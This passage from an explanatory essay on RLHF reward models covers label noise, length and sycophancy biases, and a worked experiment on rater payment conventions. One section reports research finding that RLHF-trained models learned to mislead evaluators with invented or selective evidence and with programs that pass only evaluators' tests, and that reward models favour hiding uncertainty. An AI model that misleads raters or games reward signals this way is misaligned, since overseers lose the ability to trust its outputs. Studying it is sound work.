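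Accuracy also hides changes that cancel. With 10% of labels swapped, 11% of the test pairs changed order, but the loss of accuracy was only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. (Retraining on clean labels would change the order of some pairs too, so the swaps may not account for all of them.)

Random swaps also affected how scores varied with answer length, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. Wu reports that the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% swaps and fell back to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores were bunched near zero. Still, a reward model trained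 on pure noise ranked answers partly by length. Half-swapped labels carry no information about length, so the raters can't have caused this. It must come from the underlying language model or the training procedure. A correlation between length and score therefore doesn't prove that the raters followed a length convention.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, selected by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to the model learning mostly from close pairs.

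This explanation is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Reversing a pair that splits 55/45 moves its gap only from 0.20 to −0.20, while reversing one that splits 95/5 moves it from 2.94 to −2.94. The effect is probably real, because it appeared in both kinds of reward model, but its cause is unclear.

None of these swaps imitates human confusion very well. A confused rater tends to choose at random on a close pair, which changes few of the totals, whereas Wu reversed every close label. Random swaps also affect all topics equally, while people misread some kinds of answer more than others. The 16.3% and 32.6% are in addition to any errors in the original labels, so a developer can't use them to determine how much confusion is acceptable in a dataset.

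### Changing one feature

A reward model may score long answers highly because the long ones in its training data were better. Edited pairs, like those used earlier to test raters, can show whether it rewards length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

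Across reward models and AI judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly preferred it too. As with the earlier length edits, the test can't show whether the preference for lists is a taste or a convention.

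Part of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes. If 70% of people prefer one version, the majority of three people will favour the other 22% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often seem wrong. The correlations are harder to explain by noise. Versions with more of a feature tended to get slightly fewer human votes (an average correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model chose them clearly more often (+0.36).

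The training data suggest how this can happen. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, which is a reward gap of just 0.18 in a Bradley-Terry model. Yet that gap is enough for the answer with jargon to score higher every time if the two are otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning favors the higher score, so it can turn a slight preference in the labels into consistent use of jargon.

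To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data and marked the version without the feature as better. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people favoured the edited version fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The developer must decide beforehand that the feature is worthless. If raters sincerely like some extra explanation, the method removes that preference too.

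### Setting a feature against the right answer

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of noisy votes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a short correct solution, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly three times the length. Padding shouldn't affect how often a model prefers the correct solution to the wrong one.

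Solution length affected all five reward models. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A test that checks only for a preference for longer solutions would have missed this.

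Features other than correctness also affected the models' rankings. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions where they ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion.

To remove a reward model's bias toward length, Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between its activations on padded and short solutions. This gave a direction that represents length, and they subtracted each answer's component along it before computing the score. The method reduced the biases toward length and certainty. It failed for agreement with the user because it removed agreement with users who were right along with agreement with users who were wrong.

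Standard benchmarks barely detect such biases. RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones in areas such as safety, reasoning and chat. The five models averaged 70.1% on it before the length correction and 69.3% after. One of them led the benchmark's public ranking at the time but favored answers that agreed with mistaken users 31% of the time. Fein and colleagues conclude that their corrections do no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between first and fifth place in that ranking.

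### What a negative margin means

After training, a developer can look for pairs in which the reward model still scores the rejected answer higher. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average. In one of them, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found a similar share, 26%, for another reward model trained partly on the same dataset.

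These labels can look like mistakes because language models often disagree with them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest margins, but only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Revel and colleagues found that a language model agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs their reward model got right both before and after training on the dataset, compared with 34% of those it got wrong both times.

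A negative margin only means that a label departs from the pattern in the other labels. If most raters favor longer answers, a careful rater who picks a short, correct answer will get a negative margin, and the reliability estimates described earlier would flag her too. Ten models trained on the same labels will all give her choice a negative margin because they have learned the same pattern, and an AI judge biased toward long answers will produce the same result. A developer who deletes the pairs with negative margins may therefore delete the best evidence against a convention. It is safer to have experts inspect a sample of these pairs first, including some where the rater chose the shorter answer and some where she chose the longer one.

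### Training on different raters

Training reward models on separate groups of raters can reveal which patterns are specific to a group. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used a similar method in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model, each on a different selection of raters, and kept each person's labels together. Every pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from the other five. This let them compare how well a choice was predicted by the copies that had trained on it and by those that had not.

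When the rater had chosen the longer or more complex answer, the copies tended to predict her choice even if they hadn't been trained on any of her choices. But they tended to predict her choice of a simpler answer only after training on that pair. The same happened with answers that complied with a request and answers that refused it. The reward models had learned the general rules that longer is better and complying is better, and had memorised the exceptions. They have no memorised exceptions for new answers, so they score those by the general rules.

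In one of the two datasets, predictions were also much worse for unseen raters with at most secondary education. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics. These results are associations, and the estimates are rough because each pair had only five held-out copies.

Any two of the 25 selections shared about four fifths of their raters, so the copies had little chance to disagree. The earlier comparison between flat pay and a bonus for matching would need groups with no raters in common. It would also need at least two groups on each kind of pay, because even two flat-pay models will disagree on some pairs when their raters differ. Only disagreement between flat-pay and bonus models beyond that level points to an effect of the bonus. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence, because two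 groups can share a convention.

### Picking the best of 64

Small biases in a reward model matter more when a system searches for high scores. In a best-of-64 test, a language model writes 64 answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is checked against an independent standard. This imitates some of the pressure of reinforcement learning with much less compute.

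Wu ran the test on 200 requests. With clean labels, selection raised the average quality score by 0.335, but with half the labels swapped it did no better than a random pick. Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. That was bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only those scores will therefore see steady progress even when half the labels are swapped.

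The "gold" judge of quality in this test was the reward model trained on clean labels. It measures how far noise moved the other models from the clean one, but it can't detect faults they share with it, such as the link between length and score that the clean model already had. It also favours the clean condition, because the selecting model there learned from the same labels as the judge.

Fein and colleagues used a better standard, the correct answers to mathematics problems. Their reward models picked a correct solution 62.1% of the time, and 62.8% after the length correction. The gain is small because length already had little influence among those candidates. For questions of taste, the independent standard has to come from new human judgements, preferably by raters who have time to read and no reason to match anyone else's answers.

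### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Human judges are no protection if the answers have become better at fooling them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training makes answers better at this. In one task, a model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. In the other, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

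| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wrong answers about stories now came with invented or selective evidence, and wrong programs passed the tests evaluators thought of.

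Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators became more confident in their mistakes, but the pay for judging programs encouraged them to claim confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 if the evaluator claimed certainty and $4 if she claimed 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who thinks she has a 60% chance of being right would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against reading these answers as true probabilities.

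Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the ICLR 2026 blog track. They went through the code and found that the reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model that had to answer received only the opening, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. Training under these conditions can teach a model to be persuasive but not to be correct.

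Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair defence of a reward model with gaps in its knowledge, but a weaker one of cutting the story given to the model that answers. The original paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts.

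The missing text alone doesn't produce the original pattern, although the critique attributes the problem entirely to it. When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. They also reran only one of the three versions and used no human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. It remains uncertain how strong the effect is when the training is sound.

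Later work on reward models provides evidence that the incentive exists, though not for the size of the effect. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored wrong answers higher when stated flatly than with an admission of doubt. A language model trained on such scores would learn to hide its uncertainty, which a rater who can't check the answer would need to know about.

### Why careful raters can be fooled

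The programming task shows how this can happen to a rater who does everything right. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Suppose 40 of 100 programs work, and a rater approves any program that passes two simple tests. Before training, 15 of the 60 faulty programs also pass both, so she approves 55 programs, of which 73% work. Training then rewards passing simple tests. If 45 of the faulty programs now pass, she approves 85, of which only 47% work.

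The rater has been as careful as before and still prefers working programs, but the faults are now in places she doesn't check. Passing two simple tests was decent evidence that a program worked before training, but training against those tests made it poor evidence.

Better pay wouldn't solve this. For the story questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever anyone else answered, so they already had good reason to give their honest best guess. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem either.

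To test whether raters approve programs because they lack information, a developer can give a random half of them a full set of tests or a reference solution, keeping pay and time limits the same for both halves. If the informed half approves the same programs less often, the other raters were missing something they would have cared about. Giving a third group more time but no extra material would show whether raters could have found it for themselves.

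## A complete comparison worked through with numbers

The experiment below tests whether a bonus for matching other raters makes people choose long answers, and whether a reward model then learns to reward length. The raters are assigned a preference, so the right label is always known. The prices, error rates and group sizes are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

### Pairs, partners and pay

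The assigned rule is to prefer the answer with fewer factual errors. For each of several hundred questions, a writer prepares an accurate answer and a faulty one with a single error, then makes a short version of each and a long version with 100 extra words of harmless padding. A conflict pair contains the short accurate answer and the long faulty one, and an aligned pair contains the long accurate answer and the short faulty one.

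Each rater judges 20 conflict pairs and 20 aligned pairs in random order and sees each question only once. Every pair comes with a fact sheet, so raters can find the error without knowing the subject. The software randomizes which answer appears on the left separately for each rater, so raters can't coordinate by always clicking left.

Length is the most likely convention here because it takes little effort to observe, like the signals Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe. With equal numbers of conflict and aligned pairs, length is unrelated to accuracy.

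The experimenter assigns raters at random to three groups, or arms. Everyone earns the same hourly wage. In two of the arms, raters also earn a bonus on each pair, in cents, according to this table:

| | Partner picks the accurate answer | Partner picks the faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks the accurate answer | 12 | 0 |
| Rater picks the faulty answer | 0 | 8 |

In the *fixed-partner arm*, the partner judged the pairs beforehand and picked the accurate answer every time, and the experimenter truthfully tells the raters this. Picking the accurate answer earns 12 cents and picking the faulty one earns nothing, so following the rule is the only best reply. The idea comes from Houser and Kurzban, who used computer partners, but here the partner is a person in both arms.

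In the *live-partner arm*, each rater's partner is another rater in the same arm, drawn at random for each pair. If everyone else follows the rule, a rater's best reply is to follow it too. If everyone else picks the longer answer, her best reply is to pick it too, because matching earns her 8 cents on a conflict pair and 12 cents on an aligned one, while differing earns her nothing. Everyone picking the shorter answer is also an equilibrium. Even a rater who knows which answer is accurate expects to earn more by picking the long, faulty one if she thinks her partner is more than 60% likely to pick it.

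The higher bonus for matching on the accurate answer favours honesty less than it appears to. Raters who read carefully and are right 88% of the time earn an average of 9.4 cents per pair, because they sometimes fail to match. Raters who all go by length always match, so they earn 10 cents per pair without reading.

Raters in the *flat-pay arm* get the same rule and earn 10 cents per pair whatever they choose. This arm shows how they label without a financial incentive to match.

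Raters don't see each other's labels or their own earnings until the end, so a convention can arise only from what they expect of each other. If raters saw the labels as they came in, the experimenter could see whether a convention spreads, but would then have to treat each group, rather than each rater, as one observation.

### From error rates to confusion and convention

With a known right answer, the earlier mixture formula becomes simpler. Raters who are neither confused nor following the convention always pick the accurate answer. Assume that confused raters pick each answer half the time. If c is the share of labels that come from confusion and k the share that come from the length convention, then

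errors on aligned pairs = c/2

errors on conflict pairs = c/2 + k

So c is twice the error rate on aligned pairs, and k is the difference between the two error rates. Suppose the experiment gives the results in the top three rows below.

| Arm | Errors on conflict pairs | Errors on aligned pairs | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 16% | 16% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Fixed partner | 12% | 12% | 0.24 | 0 |
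| Live partner | 27% | 12% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Live partner, if it had only added confusion | 19.5% | 19.5% | 0.39 | 0 |

The bottom row shows what would have happened if the live partner had only confused more people. The average error rate is 19.5% in both versions of the live arm, so they differ only in how the errors are split between conflict and aligned pairs.

The fixed-partner arm can also reveal a flaw in the materials. Errors may be harder to find in long answers than in short ones, which would make conflict pairs harder regardless of pay. In that case, raters in the fixed-partner arm would make more errors on conflict pairs too.

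In the live arm, 15% of raters follow length, although their partners pick the longer answer on only 27% of conflict pairs, well below the 60% needed to make following length pay. A rater who knows which answer is accurate earns an average of 8.8 cents by picking it and 2.2 cents by picking the longer one. The raters who follow length either misjudged their partners or wanted to avoid reading. This is a coordination failure in which raters reach no equilibrium, and accurate information about the other raters might end it.

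### How many raters?

To detect the difference between 12% and 27% errors on conflict pairs, each arm needs roughly this many independent judgements:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.106 + 0.197) / 0.0225, or about 106.

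One rater's judgements are not independent, because someone who is careless on one pair is likely to be careless on others. If each rater judges m pairs and her errors have correlation ρ, the experimenter must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 conflict pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each arm then needs about 306 judgements on conflict pairs, which takes 16 raters.

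That is probably too few. A correlation of 0.1 may be right for lapses of attention, but a convention can be a fixed habit of particular raters. If the 15% of labels come from raters who pick the longer answer every time, the correlation on conflict pairs is about 0.48 and the factor is about 10. The experimenter also wants to show that the gap between the error rates on conflict and aligned pairs is wider with live partners than with fixed ones, which requires estimating four error rates instead of two.

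If raters' habits are fixed, that comparison needs about 50 raters per arm. Giving each rater more pairs would barely reduce that number, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many length followers happen to be in the group. Three arms of 50 raters produce 6,000 labels, and the bonuses come to about $600. Even then, the 95% interval for k would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.25.

### What the reward models learn

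The developer now trains one reward model on each arm's labels, using the same pairs, the same number of labels and the same starting model. We can predict the result with simple arithmetic if an answer's score is a weighted sum of its quality and its length. One fewer error counts as one unit of quality, and 100 extra words count as one unit of length. The accurate answer is always one unit higher in quality. It is one unit longer in an aligned pair and one unit shorter in a conflict pair.

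Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the accurate answer. This gives two equations:

quality weight + length weight = log(share right / share wrong on aligned pairs)

quality weight − length weight = log(share right / share wrong on conflict pairs)

In the live arm, the right-hand sides are log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. The quality weight is half their sum, 1.49, and the length weight is half their difference, 0.50.

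| Labels used for training | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.66 | 0 |
| Fixed partner | 1.99 | 0 |
| Live partner | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| Live partner, if it had only added confusion | 1.42 | 0 |

We can use the length weight to tell a convention from extra confusion, but not the quality weight, which is nearly the same in the two bottom rows.

Two reward models can differ in scale only because one group of raters was less reliable, so it is safer to compare the ratio of the weights than the weights themselves. The same problem arises in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates scores and rater reliability together. If we multiply every score by a constant and divide every reliability by the same constant, the predictions do not change, so the paper centres the scores and rescales them to a standard size. In our comparison,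 length has a third of the weight of quality in the live arm and none in the others, and rescaling doesn't change that.

Both reward models rank all the ordinary pairs correctly. The table shows how much higher the accurate answer scores than an answer with one more error.

| Faulty answer | Lead, fixed-partner model | Lead, live-partner model |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1.99 | 1.49 |
| 100 words longer | 1.99 | 0.99 |
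| 400 words longer | 1.99 | −0.50 |

Both models would therefore score the accurate answer higher every time in a test on pairs like those in training. The live-partner model scores the faulty answer higher only when the length gap is about three times as large as any in its training data. At a gap of four units, length adds 2.0 points to the faulty answer's score, more than the 1.49 points the error subtracts.

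The live raters would not make this mistake as a group. A rater who always picks the longer answer does so whether it is 100 or 400 words longer. If the other raters ignore length, 73% of the labels would still favour the accurate answer at the 400-word gap, but the reward model predicts only 38%. The long, faulty answer is therefore a gamed output that comes partly from the convention and partly from the reward model's assumption that each extra word counts the same. Training on pairs with many different length gaps would help correct that assumption.

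The problem shows up when each model picks the best of 64 candidates. Suppose the candidates' error counts and lengths are independent and roughly normally distributed, with standard deviations of one error and 200 words. The fixed-partner model's picks have about 2.3 fewer errors than the average candidate and are of average length. The live-partner model's picks have about 1.9 fewer errors and are about 260 words longer than average.

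A reward model built from a language model has no separate weight for length, so the developer has to measure the effect of length with edited answers, such as new sets of the four versions used here. Two thousand labels per arm are enough to estimate two weights but may be too few to train a large reward model well.

Chance differences between training runs also matter. By training several copies of a reward model and comparing their scores with those of copies trained on the original labels, Wu could detect swapped labels even when they made up only 10% of the data. Developers normally have no clean reference for such a comparison, but the fixed-partner arm here is close to one.

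### The nearest existing studies

As of October 2026, five searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no study that assigns raters to different payment rules and then trains a reward model on each group's labels. The searches did not cover journals or the rest of the web, so such a study may exist.

The closest precedent varies instruction instead of pay. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared pairs of routes. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they could check a reward function learned from these comparisons against it.

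The experimenters randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two ways of judging routes: by the points collected on the part shown, or by regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed the relevant number for each route. People's choices shifted toward the routes that number favored. At almost every dataset size, the reward functions learned from these choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices.

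In another experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate the number themselves. In both groups, people's labels moved toward the method they had learned. The reward functions learned from the regret group's labels improved, but those from the points group's labels did comparatively poorly. Labels can therefore fit a training method's assumptions better without producing a better reward function, so it is worth training reward models as well as counting errors.

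Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, and gave each replacement the same pairs. Their use of the same pairs in every arm is worth copying, but an experiment about confusion needs to keep the participants who misunderstood.

Other studies vary pay but measure only its effect on the labels. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) combined clearer rules with a bonus for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. The clearer rules raised it by 13 points according to the text and 24 according to a table caption. By either figure, a small difference in the instructions could have a larger effect than the difference in pay, which is another reason to keep the rest of the wording identical in all three arms.

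*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) had workers name the emotion in tweets. It randomly assigned each worker a description of a 10-cent bonus and either easier or harder tweets. Liu, Cai and colleagues paid a bonus in their golden-question experiment but did not train a reward model on the resulting labels. Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction scores in training, but to reward language models, not to pay human raters.

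### When nobody knows the right answer

Questions of taste have no answer known to be right, so they produce no conflict pairs. Without conflict pairs, the error rates are undefined and the simple formulas for c and k no longer apply. The fixed-partner arm must also be dropped, because a partner judging matters of taste can only follow his own preferences, and a bonus for matching him would pay the rater to guess them.

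The developer can still compare live partners with flat pay. The developer makes two versions of each pair, one with A longer and one with B longer, and shows each rater only one of them. Suppose that under flat pay, A's share is 6 points higher when A is the longer answer than when B is, and that with live partners it is 21 points higher. The 6 points may come from a taste for detail or from habit. The extra 15 points appeared with the matching bonus, so they probably don't come from taste.

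This comparison uses group averages, so it needs no repeated items. Comparing the reward models' length weights doesn't need them either, and neither does testing whether raters favour the answer on the left. But none of these shows whether the matching bonus also changed how carefully people read. Testing that requires the same rater to judge some pairs again after a delay.

Suppose raters have firm views, but each label has a chance c of being a guess. Two labels from the same rater then match with probability

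(1 + (1 − c)²) / 2

With the values of c from the assigned task, raters would repeat their choice 73% of the time under flat pay. In the live arm, they would repeat it 79% of the time if c is 0.24 and 15% of raters follow the convention, or 69% of the time if live partners had instead raised c to 0.39. Mild preferences would lower all three figures, so the developer should compare the arms with each other and not use the formula to calculate c.

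If circles among three answers (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) become rarer when the bonus begins, this may also be a sign that raters are following the convention of going by length. Chen and colleagues show that under their payment rule, going by length removes circles, whereas misreporting based on a rater's own opinion can only make them more common.

Repeats still don't detect raters who consistently misread the criterion, so the developer can't use them to show that the arms are alike. The developer also can't make the arms equally consistent by matching raters by background, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency between a rater's own scores. The developer therefore has to assign raters to arms at random.

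Running both tasks with the same people would help link the results. Raters could judge the questions of taste before the assigned pairs, so that the rule about errors doesn't influence their tastes. If the raters who chose by length on the assigned pairs account for most of the extra 15 points on matters of taste, the two tasks probably measure the same behaviour.

### Reading the results

The results of the assigned task could take several forms besides the one worked through here.

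| Result | Likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Live partners raise errors only on conflict pairs | Raters coordinate on length | Ask what they expected their partners to pick |
| Live partners raise errors equally on both kinds of pair | More confusion, or less careful reading | Comprehension questions and reading times |
| Live partners raise conflict errors and lower aligned errors | People who would have guessed now go by length | Each rater's own errors |
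| Live partners raise errors only on aligned pairs | Raters coordinate on the shorter answer | Ask what they expected their partners to pick |
| Conflict errors exceed aligned errors by the same amount in all three arms | A habit, or errors that are harder to find in long answers | Mark the disputed passage in both answers |
| Conflict errors exceed aligned errors in both matching arms but not under flat pay | Raters doubt what they were told about the fixed partner | Ask what the fixed partner picked |
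| Flat pay has more errors of both kinds than the fixed partner | The bonus makes raters more careful | Reading times |
| No clear difference between the arms | No effect, or too few raters to detect one | The interval around k |

Several of these can happen together. For example, if live partners raise conflict errors from 12% to 30% and aligned errors from 12% to 15%, c has risen from 0.24 to 0.30 and k from 0 to 0.15.

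The flat-pay arm is needed to interpret the two rows about length in the matching arms. Without it, an experimenter who found a preference for length with both partners could not tell whether the preference came from an old habit or from disbelief about the fixed partner.

### What could mislead the experimenter

Some raters may not believe that the fixed partner always picked the accurate answer. If a third of those who would follow length with a live partner also follow it with the fixed one, conflict errors in the fixed-partner arm rise from 12% to 17%. The difference between the arms then falls from 15 points to 10, so the experimenter underestimates the effect of coordination.

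To detect this, the experimenter can ask each rater at the end how many times out of ten her partner picked the longer answer on conflict pairs, and pay for a correct estimate. A rater who believes the announcement will say zero. In the live arm, an estimate above six would explain why a rater followed length. Dropping raters who doubt the announcement from the fixed arm would be a mistake, because the live arm contains the same kind of people and the experimenter can't identify them there.

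Confusion can differ between the arms because matching a partner who is known to follow the rule is easier than guessing what a stranger will do. The aligned pairs measure this difference only roughly. With 50 raters per arm and a correlation of 0.1, two aligned error rates that look equal could differ by about 5 points, and the two values of c by about 10. Since k is a difference within one arm, extra confusion doesn't affect it as long as confused raters don't lean toward either length.

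The incentive to read is a more serious difference. With the fixed partner, a careful rater who is right 88% of the time earns 10.6 cents per pair and one who goes by length earns 6. With live partners who make the errors in the example, they earn 8.7 and 6.4. Careful reading therefore earns an extra 4.6 cents per pair with the fixed partner but only 2.3 with live partners. Some people may go by length with live partners because reading pays less, not because they expect others to go by length. A second fixed-partner group with bonuses of 6 and 4 cents would test this. If its errors stay near 12% on both kinds of pair, the weaker incentive is not the explanation.

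Confused people may tend to guess the longer answer rather than guess at random. If they do so 60% of the time and c is 0.24, errors are 14.4% on conflict pairs and 9.6% on aligned ones, and the formula wrongly gives a k of about 0.05. This tendency would also appear with the fixed partner, so the experimenter can estimate it there and correct the live arm for it.

The correction assumes that confused raters lean the same way in both arms, and group totals can't confirm this. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes FactorBT, a model in which a rater sometimes answers according to quality and sometimes under the influence of irrelevant features of the task. Under such a model, 39% of the live labels could depend on length and favour the longer answer 69% of the time. This would produce errors on 27% of conflict pairs and 12% of aligned ones, the same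 rates as the original mixture, in which 24% of labels are even guesses and 15% always favour the longer answer.

These possibilities are easier to tell apart in individual raters' records. A rater who always picks the longer answer gets all 20 of her aligned pairs right and all 20 of her conflict pairs wrong. A rater who picks the longer answer 69% of the time gets about 14 aligned pairs and 6 conflict pairs right. A rater who read the rule backwards and picks the answer with more errors gets all 40 pairs wrong. If all the confused raters had read the rule backwards, a 12% error rate would mean that they produced 12% of the labels, not 24%.

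Assigned preferences can be easier to apply than real ones, because a rater with a fact sheet has a definite error to find. Ordinary pairs can be much less clear. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time on pairs from HH-RLHF. A rater who sees little difference between two answers has more reason to fall back on length, and she has no stated rule for predicting what her partner will look for. The k of 0.15 could therefore be too low for questions of taste. It could also be too high, since raters may enjoy giving their own opinion more than checking facts.

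Skill with an assigned rule may not carry over to other tasks either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a way of judging in one game and then tested them in another. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned the harder regret method followed it no more closely than the control group did. The researchers suspect that fatigue was the reason.

The experimenter can measure part of this problem by randomly varying the difficulty within each arm, for example by giving some pairs an obvious error and others a subtle one. If k is 0.10 on the easy pairs and 0.20 on the hard ones, ordinary pairs with small differences in quality may well have a k above 0.15. Estimating k separately at each level takes more raters than the 50 per arm calculated above.
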